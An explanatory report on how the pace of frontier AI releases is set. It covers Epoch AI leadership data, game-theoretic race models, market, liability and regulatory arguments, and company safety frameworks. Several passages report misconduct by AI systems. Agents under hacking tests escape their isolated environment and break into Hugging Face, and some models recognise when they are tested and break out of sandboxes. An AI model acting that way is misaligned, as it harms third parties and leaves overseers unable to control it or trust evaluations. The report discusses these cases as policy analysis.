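# Institutional options for governing the pace of frontier AI model releases

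## What does it mean to set the pace of frontier AI releases?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached. Few companies build such models: OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, with DeepSeek, Alibaba and a few others in China some months behind. A release makes a model available outside the company that built it. Setting the pace of releases means deciding, or at least influencing, how soon and how often they happen. The company that built the model still usually picks the date, but governments, outside testers and rival companies increasingly try to influence it.

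### Where a timetable can change

Work on a new model starts with pretraining, in which the model learns basic abilities from a very large dataset. This is the most expensive and time-consuming stage, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), and delaying it tends to delay everything that follows. In autumn 2026, Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the two main reasons given by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic wanted better protection for the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model. It also wanted better alignment, meaning a closer match between the model's behaviour and its developers' intentions. Smaller research runs continued in the meantime.

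After pretraining, the developer trains the model further, with much of this training using reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. This stage has no natural end, so the developer stops when it judges the model good enough, and it can add weeks of work if tests reveal problems. Some developers commit in advance to a capability threshold, a level of measured ability that triggers extra safeguards or a delay. Before the model goes any further, a developer or regulator can also require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is acceptably safe for a stated use.

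A company's own staff usually get a new model first. Internal deployment is a company's use of its own model for its own work, before any release or without one. That work can include building the next model. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their most capable models in-house for months. One way to slow this stage is a waiting period, a fixed time during which a company may not put a newly trained model to a stated use. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier. During that time it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, though safety and security research is exempt. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter piece, objects that Anthropic itself decides which research falls into each category.

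The developer may then choose a staged release, opening the model to selected users before everyone else, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In a general release, people use the model through a chat product or through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send requests to the model. The developer still runs the model on computers it controls after general release, so it can tighten the safeguards or withdraw access. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and informal negotiations ended the suspension within weeks, as Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) recount in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*.

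Developers cannot withdraw an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, once copies are in circulation. Many frontier developers never publish the weights of their best models, but others soon publish the weights of comparable ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average.

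### Development and release

A delay at one of these points can affect two different speeds. The pace of development is how fast the capabilities of the best models grow, whether or not anyone outside the company can use them. The pace of release is how soon and how often new frontier models reach outside users.

A company can slow development without slowing releases. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors in the filing for its stock-market listing that it had delayed pretraining its next base model by more than a month. Two weeks later it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Tech Trenches reports both events and concludes that Anthropic's products kept arriving while a training run that customers couldn't see was delayed, though this depends on Anthropic's account being right. A company can also delay a release while development continues. If it keeps a finished model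 in-house for six months, its engineers may be using the model to build its successor during that time.

Much of the public argument uses "pacing" for both the building and the release of models. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI systems above a specified capability level. Holding back a release does not count as pacing under that definition, as ChinaTalk states explicitly. A commentary in Observer argues nearly the opposite, that investment and research should continue as before and checks should apply when a model leaves the laboratory. People who agree that the frontier needs pacing may therefore want incompatible policies.

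### The recent rhythm

Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, or standardised tests, into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, becoming the first of 17 models to take the lead between then and June 2026. Epoch AI calculates that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. The longest since GPT-4 was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* interprets this as a sign of much fiercer competition, but acknowledges that GPT-4 was an outlier when it appeared.

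The figure needs some care because Epoch counts any increase in the score, however small, as a change of leader. Epoch says that several leads would lengthen moderately if it counted only statistically significant changes. Small differences can also keep a model from counting as the leader. In Epoch's data, Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, scored 161.00 against 161.29 for the leader, GPT-5.5 Pro, a difference far inside the margin of error of both scores.

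Epoch also dates each lead from a model's release, so the seven-week median measures how often new leaders reach the public. It is little evidence of how long those models had existed before release. If every company delayed every release by four more months, the median would not change.

Still, seven weeks is a useful measure of how far a delay sets a company back. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week postponement "very substantial", reasoning that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

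### Why the date became a public question

Two events in 2026 turned release dates from a commercial matter into a political one. In April, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and that partner organisations were already using it to repair their systems ahead of the public release. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that AI found many of them. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident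 and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that a research model the company never meant to release drove most of the attack. Later in July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave the attack and AI's growing role in building its own successors as his two reasons for wanting slower progress.

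Mythos Preview raised the question of who should get a powerful tool first and how long everyone else should wait. The damage at Hugging Face raised a different problem, because it came from an unreleased model with no release date.

### Four ways of choosing a date

Under market competition, each company decides when to release a model by considering whether it expects to profit and what its rivals are about to do. Its restraint comes from its own interest in avoiding lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its reputation.

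Voluntary restraint is when a company chooses to postpone a training run or hold back a finished model, and coordination is when several companies do so together. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

In third-party evaluation, a body that the company does not control tests a model or the company's safety practices. The most intrusive form is the embedded evaluator, an outsider with ongoing, employee-like access inside the company. Anthropic committed in September 2026 to accept this form of evaluation.

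Government regulation can be limited to pre-release review, in which a public body examines a model before release and may or may not have the power to refuse it. It can also extend to blocking power, the legal authority to forbid or postpone a release, a training run or internal deployment.

A country can combine these. The commentary in Observer, for example, proposes that the government set baseline standards while independent organisations work out the tests.

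### Two ways to be wrong

Anyone who picks a release date can make two mistakes. They can release a dangerous model and expose people to harm that a delay or better safeguards would have prevented, or they can hold back a safe model that people would have found useful. Amodei, explaining why he feels the harm of delay, mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Holding back a model can also weaken security, because defenders go without a tool that would have helped them.

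For a given quality of testing, a stricter rule lets through fewer dangerous models but stops more safe ones. Better tests can reduce both mistakes, which is a large part of the case for spending time on them. But a model is seldom permanently dangerous or safe, because the risk depends on the safeguards around it, who can use it, and the state of the systems it could attack. A model that finds software flaws may be too risky for general release in April and acceptable in June, once the owners of the software have repaired the worst of them. So the practical choice is often between release dates, and a correct judgment about a model's risks can still lead to releasing it too early or too late.

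The mistakes also differ in how easily anyone can correct them. A developer can release a held-back model later, and it can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot withdraw published weights. Withdrawing a model also does not undo harm already done.

### What to ask of each arrangement

Organizations without formal authority over AI releases can still influence their timing. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) both test AI models. UK AISI has no power to block models, but its testing can still change a release date if a company waits for the results. A commentary in Observer points out that whoever sets testing standards will have significant influence over how quickly AI leaves the laboratory.

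*On what information?* The developer nearly always knows the most, and outsiders know only what it lets them see. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the request covered only 7 to 13 July, although OpenAI's own timeline of the agents' unauthorised messages begins on 12 May. Similarly, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date of the training run it postponed. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement to investors would carry legal risk.

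A company's decision about pace binds only that company, an agreement binds those who join it, and a national law binds those whom the country's authorities can reach. An American rule may not bind Chinese developers, whose models have trailed the American frontier by only about seven months on average, according to an Epoch estimate that ChinaTalk cites. The choice of which activities to cover matters just as much, since a rule about releases alone would not have applied to the model that attacked Hugging Face.

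Release rules differ in what happens when nobody has made a decision. A company may not sell a new medicine until the regulator approves it, whereas most software can be released without approval. A law on AI models could adopt either default, or could let a release go ahead if the reviewer misses a deadline. The default largely determines which mistake an overworked reviewer will make, holding models in a queue or letting them out unexamined. Delays matter commercially, since a two-month review would last longer than the median lead at the top of Epoch's index.

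Companies and regulators face different consequences for mistakes about when to release a model. A company that releases a harmful model may have to face courts, customers and investors. An official who approves one can expect blame, but an official who delays a useful one often escapes it because nobody can identify the people the model would have helped. This gives regulators a reason to favour delay. Under regulatory capture, a regulator comes to serve some or all of the firms it regulates rather than the public, and it may then approve favoured firms' models quickly while making their competitors wait.

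Responsibility is hardest to assign when officials act through informal pressure, because the company and the government can each blame the other if the negotiated release date turns out badly. In June 2026, besides the action against Anthropic, the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider such "presidential regulation" less transparent, less accountable and less stable than statutes or ordinary rule-making.

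## What pace does market competition set?

When each company picks its own release dates, the first to release gets most of the reward for being first, but a dangerous model can harm its rivals and the public. Companies may therefore move faster than any of them would choose if they decided together. Several formal models describe how this happens, and one also describes conditions under which rivals would slow down without any outside rule.

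### A race to cut precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins, so taking precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. If the winner chose safety level s, its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

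When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety level s slightly raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also makes a disaster more likely, but only if this team wins, which has a probability of 1/n with n teams. The expected gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that formula gives more than 1.

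With two teams and both μ and e set to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. If both could commit to full safety, each would still win half the time and would be twice as well off. Neither can achieve this alone, because a team that raises its own safety mainly makes the other more likely to win. With five teams, the risk rises to 80%. If the two teams mind losing only half as much, they choose full safety and the risk disappears.

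Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the race can become more dangerous when all teams know one another's capabilities. The leader then takes only as much care as its lead over the runner-up allows, and the risk in the two-team example rises from 50% to 67%.

The teams in this race choose their precautions but not any dates, so the race has no timeline. For a frontier developer, the closest equivalent would be cutting safety tests short to release sooner.

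### Gan's model of the speed of development

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, attaches dates to a model of competition among three AI companies. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research gets a fixed 5%. Each company picks one constant share for capability research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

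Every company's computing power doubles every six months, whatever it does. Quadrupling computing power only doubles the pace of capability research. That research also speeds up as models improve, because the models help with the research. Safety research adds knowledge month by month, and a year of it cuts the danger at every later level of capability by almost two thirds.

The danger in the model is that a company loses control of its AI or that the AI fails catastrophically. Running an AI adds some risk every month, and training a more capable one adds risk with each step up in capability. A catastrophe at any company destroys the future value of all three. If no catastrophe occurs, each company keeps its business, and one of them also wins a prize that represents commercial leadership. Finishing early raises a company's chance of winning the prize, from one in three when all three finish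 together to 55% when it finishes a year ahead of both rivals.

Slowing down a little buys surprisingly little time. If x is the percentage of computing power that goes to capability research and T is the length of the takeoff period in months, Gan's arrival formula works out as:

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

At x = 50, this gives the 18 months of the full-speed race. Halving the share to 25 makes the square root 1.414 and the bracket 1.828, so the right-hand side is about 3.59 and T is 22.1 months. A company that gives up half its research therefore arrives only about four months later. Diminishing returns explain part of this, because half the computing power still delivers about 71% of the pace. The rest comes from growth in computing power, which gives a slower company more machines by the time it reaches each later stage.

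Gan compares the race with a common rule, a single research share that binds all three companies and maximises their combined payoff.

| Situation in Gan's model | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, but arriving early wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
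| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four companies racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Gan's introduction also gives a 4.1% risk under a common rule, but that figure comes from a variant in which every company puts 25% of its computing power into safety. Racing in that variant carries a 53.6% risk, down from 75%. The drop is smaller than one might expect from five times the safety effort, because the companies respond to the lower danger by raising their research share to 75%.

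A research share of 0.06% is nearly a halt at first. But by month 69 the company's computing power has grown almost 3,000-fold, so that share amounts to more than all the computing power it had at the start. The common rule counts only the companies' own gains and losses, not the public's, so in the model even purely self-interested companies would prefer to go nearly four times slower, provided that their rivals did too.

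### Why no company takes the extra month

When each of the three companies is putting half of its computing power into research, the total hazard would fall by 0.083 if all of them took one more month, which Gan writes as 8.3% a month. The probability of catastrophe would drop from 75% to about 73%.

A company that waits alone achieves only a third of that reduction, about 2.75%. It also loses 0.25% by receiving its future profits a month later, and another 2.5% because falling behind its rivals lowers its chance of winning the prize. These losses exactly cancel the benefit, so the company has no reason to slow down.

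Without the prize for speed, a company would accept another month's delay whenever a month's delay by everyone would cut the total hazard by more than 0.75%. That is three times the 0.25% it loses by receiving its profits a month later, because the company counts only a third of the danger its speed creates. Gan calls this undercounting the "hazard externality". Discounting and the hazard externality together account for only 0.75 percentage points of the 8.3%, so the contest for the prize must account for the other 7.5.

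Removing the prize from Gan's model closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. If Gan first makes each company count all the danger from its own research, however, the prize accounts for only 39% of the gap. The two estimates differ because the two causes reinforce each other, and their average is 65%.

The table shows that each company races harder when it has more competitors. This could matter if Meta has joined the leaders, as *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) suggests. The result depends partly on Gan's assumption that adding companies spreads the same total danger among more of them. If each additional company instead adds its own full share of danger, companies may do less research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculates.

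Gan also finds that companies would slow to the common-rule pace if they all published their capability findings immediately. No company could then get ahead, because each company's research would advance everyone equally and endanger everyone equally. Publishing a finished model's weights some months later would not have this effect, since the developer would keep its head start until then. Gan does not account for foreign rivals, who could read the same findings.

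### What Gan assumes

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs. *How to pace the US frontier*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, offers both as judgments in a worked example, which is also the source for the number of companies. Gan assumed the 50% research share himself, then adjusted the strength of the contest until racing companies would choose exactly that share. The importance of the prize therefore follows from his other assumptions, because the prize is the only thing in the model that can explain why companies race so hard. The 69 months and the 6% are results, but they depend on the same inputs.

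The fit fails in some plausible cases. No strength of contest makes companies settle on a 50% research share if the takeoff period at full speed lasts less than about 13 months, or if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, because discounting and the hazard externality alone then push companies beyond 50%. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5 to 10%, though he argues the figure for a full-speed takeoff should be higher. In his lower case, where the probability is 25%, a common rule still reduces the risk to 3.8%, but the prize accounts for only 44% of the gap on average.

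The result also depends on safety research advancing during the extra months. If Gan removes the growth of safety knowledge from the model, delay only prolongs people's exposure to dangerous systems, and companies do not slow down even under a common rule. People who doubt that safety research can keep up with capability, or that it needs more time, dispute this assumption.

The model also assumes that companies earn nothing from giving customers computing power before the takeoff period ends. When four companies race, they put 95% of their computing power into capability research and 5% into safety, leaving none for customers. A real company with bills to pay could not do that, so the model probably exaggerates how hard companies would race.

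### From development to release

Gan models how fast companies develop AI but not when they release it. Applying his results to release dates requires assuming that commercial leadership goes to whoever reaches customers first. Under that assumption, and at the strength of contest that Gan fitted, delaying release by a month for more testing would lower a company's chance of leading the market from 33.3% to 31.7% against two equally matched rivals. The loss is small, but the company bears all of it, while the benefit of catching a dangerous flaw is spread across its competitors and the public. Companies would therefore probably test for less time than they would jointly choose.

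Slower development need not mean fewer releases, though. Under Gan's common rule, almost 95% of computing power would go to customers, compared with 45% in the race. Companies might well then compete by turning existing capabilities into more products.

### When rivals might slow down by themselves

In Gan's model, companies choose their research shares once and cannot react to one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and see what the other does. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster can happen only while the more capable firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle. A disaster ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profits grow with its own capability, at a rate α, and shrink as its rival improves, at a rate β.

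The firms could both race at full speed forever. They could also pace, which means that a leader not too far beyond the safe level waits, the follower catches up, and then both advance only as fast as safety research does. Which of these can last depends on how dangerous racing is. Take α = 2 and β = 1, and let safety research move at half of the firms' maximum speed. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in a single number, the effective hazard, and in this example it has two cutoffs:

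- Below 0.5, the danger is too small to hold anyone back. Each firm does better by racing whatever its rival does, and permanent pacing breaks down.
- Between 0.5 and 1, either outcome can last. Both firms prefer pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. In one example, with an effective hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races straight away.
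- Above 1, perpetual racing is no longer stable. A leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does.

Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If safety research moves at 90% of the firms' maximum speed, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because a firm that paces then gives up very little growth.

Forlini raises the game-theoretic objection that a coordinated effort fails if one party refuses to comply. This holds at intermediate levels of danger, where the leader's restraint depends on what it expects from its rival, but not at high levels, where slowing down is in the leader's interest regardless. Nobody has estimated which range the real AI industry is in. Fudenberg and Koh's results are purely theoretical, and they assume that both firms know how dangerous racing is, whereas the heads of the real companies publicly disagree about this.

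Secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm that hides its internal progress until it deploys a model can race unnoticed and build a lead before its rival responds. When danger is in the middle range, pacing lasts only if the rival's response comes soon enough, but when danger is high, pacing can last however long the response takes. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly keep their best models in-house for months, which may make it harder for their rivals to hold back.

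Armstrong and his co-authors found instead that more information increased the risk, because each team in their model makes a single choice. Learning that a rival is close behind then only gives the leader a reason to take fewer precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to a rival's burst of speed by speeding up too, and that threat works only if they can see the burst.

### Will customers punish an unsafe product?

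The main argument for leaving release dates to the market is that companies already have good reasons to be careful. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made this argument at Salesforce's Dreamforce conference in September 2026, telling the audience that AI needed no new laws or regulations (Stanciuc, 2026, *"We don't need any new laws," Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). According to Under30CEO, a site for company founders, Huang reasons that AI models are complicated but ordinary software, so engineers can control them with existing tools. He also argues that no company has a reason to ship something unsafe, because it would lose customers.

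Huang said that a company should hold back anything it is not confident is safe, and he rejected the idea that companies must choose between speed and safety, as ETV Bharat's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Safety Is "An Engineering Problem"* (2026) reports. Days later he still wanted the industry to develop AI "as fast as we can", according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* (2026). Nvidia sells the hardware that AI companies train and run their models on, so a slowdown would cost it money. Under30CEO reports that AI chip stocks fell worldwide after Amodei called for one. Nvidia's financial interest is a reason to check Huang's argument carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

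His argument is strongest when the customer suffers the harm, notices it and can go elsewhere. A business whose AI agent deletes its files will look for a different agent. The argument is much weaker when the victim is someone else. A person who wants help breaking into a computer will not leave a developer because its model is too willing to help. And OpenAI had never released the model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, so that model had no customers who could leave.

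*黄仁勋：AI安全无需新立法，市场力量已足够* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the same talk, reports that Huang thinks a company should pace its releases until it is sure the market will accept the product. Market acceptance is a different standard from safety, because buyers can be happy with a model that endangers other people.

Companies can also make honest mistakes. Under30CEO gives the example of the security company CrowdStrike, whose faulty software update grounded flights around the world in 2024. CrowdStrike had a strong commercial reason to avoid this. Fear of losing customers can stop a company from releasing a product it knows is unsafe, but is much less likely to prevent harm from a fault the company has missed.

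Large business customers could catch some of those faults by running their own tests. Salesforce moved cautiously with Koa, a model for managing customer relationships that it built on an open Nvidia model and first used internally. It planned to start customer pilots in October 2026, with organisations including Formula 1 and UChicago Medicine, and expected wider availability by winter. But the Nvidia model was already available to anyone. This kind of testing delays a business's own use of AI, but it delays the release of a frontier model only if the developer waits for the results. Businesses also mostly want to know whether a model does their work reliably, and they learn little from testing that about whether a stranger could use it to attack a power grid.

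### Liability and insurance

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected a coordinated slowdown the same week. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports that he said each company was responsible for making sure its technology was safe. He expects trust to become one of the main differences between competing models, because people will not want agents that ignore their instructions. He adds that companies are liable if their systems cause harm, according to Mathur (2026), in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he agreed with Huang that market pressure would hold companies accountable.

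Liability can be expensive. Meta recently settled child-safety claims about its social platforms for $18 billion, according to Under30CEO. But that prospect will delay a release only if the company expects a court to trace the harm to its model and the bill to exceed the profit from launching sooner. Liability should therefore work best against common, traceable harms that a company can afford to pay for. It is less effective against catastrophes, because a company can lose only what it owns. In Gan's model, companies race even though they already lose everything in a catastrophe.

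Insurance could show developers some of the future cost of a model before they release it. An insurer that charges more for a poorly tested model, or refuses to cover it, gives the developer a reason to keep testing. To do this well, the insurer needs to estimate the risk, but a new frontier model has little claims history. A single flaw could also harm thousands of customers on the same day. Insurers tend to limit cover for such losses, which would leave the largest risks with the public.

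Zuckerberg's own example is Muse, a Meta model that he says the company delayed for several months to work on safety and security, without asking its competitors to wait. That is longer than the typical seven-week stay at the top of Epoch AI's index, so if his account is accurate, a company can sometimes withstand a substantial delay. But he said Meta did it because it was right for people and for the company, so it is unclear how much liability or the fear of losing customers mattered. Meta also had no lead to lose if its models reached the frontier only in October, as Forlini suggests.

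Zuckerberg also argues that companies can make AI safer by using most of their computing power to serve people, as Meta has committed to do, instead of racing to build self-improving AI. In Gan's model, that would mean a lower research share for one company. Even if one of the three companies cuts its share to the common-rule level, the other two only reduce theirs from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement that a rule for everyone would bring. One company's restraint therefore lowers the risk in the model, but by far too little to support Zuckerberg's argument.

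### The race to the top

Competition can also spread good practices. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top", in which a company benefits from adopting a responsible practice and so gives its rivals a reason to copy it. Amodei says this idea was part of the reason for founding Anthropic.

His most concrete example is hiring. He writes that many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media. Published safety research can also spread, since competitors can use it directly.

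Amodei does not claim that this always wins, and he calls the race to the bottom "very real." He also admits to a tension in his own strategy, because a leading company has more influence over the others, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Since he runs the company, an outsider would want to check this claim.

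Companies show some sign of copying one another. After Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, Altman said OpenAI would take a similar approach. Zuckerberg opposed a joint slowdown but described independent evaluators as "industry best practice", according to Mathur. But some of this may be a response to political pressure after the summer's incidents, and Zuckerberg says Meta was already using outside evaluators.

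These examples concern safety practices, not release dates. In September 2026, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that no company supporting Amodei's proposal had named a forthcoming model that it would release later as a result. The companies' most concrete commitments concerned evaluators, monitoring, safety standards and coordination. Anthropic later postponed a training run but kept releasing models.

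The race models suggest that this difference arises because a company that adopts a good testing practice can advertise it to customers and recruits, while a company that waits gives its rivals time to get ahead. Better safety work can still reduce the danger without changing the pace, as it does in Gan's model. The White House Accord of September 2026 likewise commits its signatories to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed.

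TechRadar also objects that companies worried about the pace already control their own research schedules and release calendars. They do, but they don't control their rivals'. Whether a worried company should slow down alone depends on how its rivals would respond and how large the danger is, and Gan disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh about this.

### Testing time, release dates and revenue

Release dates roughly show the pace that competition has produced. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November, two or three months apart. TechRadar notes that Anthropic's September models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came out the same month that both companies' leaders were calling for restraint.

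These dates don't show how long each model was tested. A company can test one version while it trains the next, and a modest update may need less testing than a new base model. Showing that competition shortens testing would require knowing when each model was ready, how long the testers had, and whether a rival's launch changed the plan.

Even a pause in testing can be hard to interpret. In 2026, Anthropic paused outside testing of its unreleased models' hacking abilities and briefly stopped its own tests. This could delay a release if the company waits for testing to resume, or the company could release a model with less testing.

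Revenue matters just as much, because it determines what a company loses by waiting. Gan assumed a value for a head start instead of estimating it from sales, and his results are very sensitive to that assumption. If a head start matters half as much as he assumed, the three racing companies put 8% of their computing power into research instead of 50%, and the takeoff period lasts 29 months. If it matters twice as much, they put in 95%, and the period lasts less than 15 months.

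The size of that advantage depends on how easily customers can switch. Under30CEO advises founders to keep a second AI provider connected to their products, even if they barely use it. Huang says that open models have grown from about 30% of adoption at the start of 2025 to about 70%, as companies build their own customised systems, according to ETV Bharat. Nvidia produces open models itself, so his estimate deserves some caution. If switching is easy, a company that releases two months late loses some sales for two months and can then win its customers back. But if customers build their work around whichever model arrives first and stay with it, the late company could lose business for years.

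## What happens when one company holds back a model?

In models of an AI race, a company that waits alone takes on all the disadvantages of waiting but shares the benefits with everyone else. Several companies still held models back in 2026. Some had written rules on when to wait, but those rules included exceptions for what rivals might do.

### From a test result to a delay

Most frontier developers publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities the company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers three kinds of ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. OpenAI rates a model High if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and Critical if it could open up new ones. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases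 a High model, and even while it is developing a Critical one. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

When a model crosses a threshold, the delay lasts until the company's leadership considers the safeguards good enough, so there may be no delay if they are ready in time. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was rated Critical for hacking and High for biology and chemistry. It was also the company's first public model rated High for self-improvement. OpenAI responded with more monitoring and stricter filters, as InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports.

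A company can also act only on abilities that its tests reveal. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors that models may recognise when they are being tested, which limits how well it can judge their safety, and that some abilities come to light only after release. Its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic describes its release decisions as judgement calls and admits that it may fail to spot an ability it should restrict, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

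### Exceptions for what rivals do

OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI said it would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack, so the clause may change.

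According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), Anthropic dropped its Responsible Scaling Policy's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, released that month, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The argument for both exceptions is that a careful company gains little by stopping if a careless one takes its place. OpenAI's exception depends on a rival releasing something dangerous without proper safeguards, whereas Anthropic's can apply when a rival is merely close behind. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic's exception could apply most of the time. It also removes the duty to pause in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

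Anthropic could still wait after dropping the pledge, and later in the year it did. But it waited by choice, so it could have stopped at any time. Even a firm pledge would have had this weakness to some extent, because a company can rewrite its own framework.

### Letting some users in first

The mildest way to hold back a model is a staged release. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview when it announced the model in April. *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (eido-askayo, 2026), a personal blog post, relays Anthropic's 2 June announcement that it was adding about 150 more in over 15 countries, including operators of power, water and healthcare systems. A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version with added safeguards. The wait was two months, according to UA.News' *Anthropic unveils Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos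 5.2*. During that time Anthropic gave up general sales of its most capable model.

Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models in the same class as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and that they might release them without similar safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it rated Critical for hacking, only three months later. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, and found two previously unknown flaws during testing. If Astra is in the same class as Mythos, Anthropic's head start was shorter than it expected. OpenAI did apply safeguards, however. It first released Astra to a limited number of organisations, planned to add paying users within days, and restricted some of the more advanced hacking tasks.

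Google used a similar approach with Gemini 4 Carbon. It gave a small group of cyber defenders access on 28 October, 13 days before it began selling the model more widely on 10 November, according to Newsbricks' *Google Launches Gemini 4Carbon With Advanced AI Capabilities* (2026).

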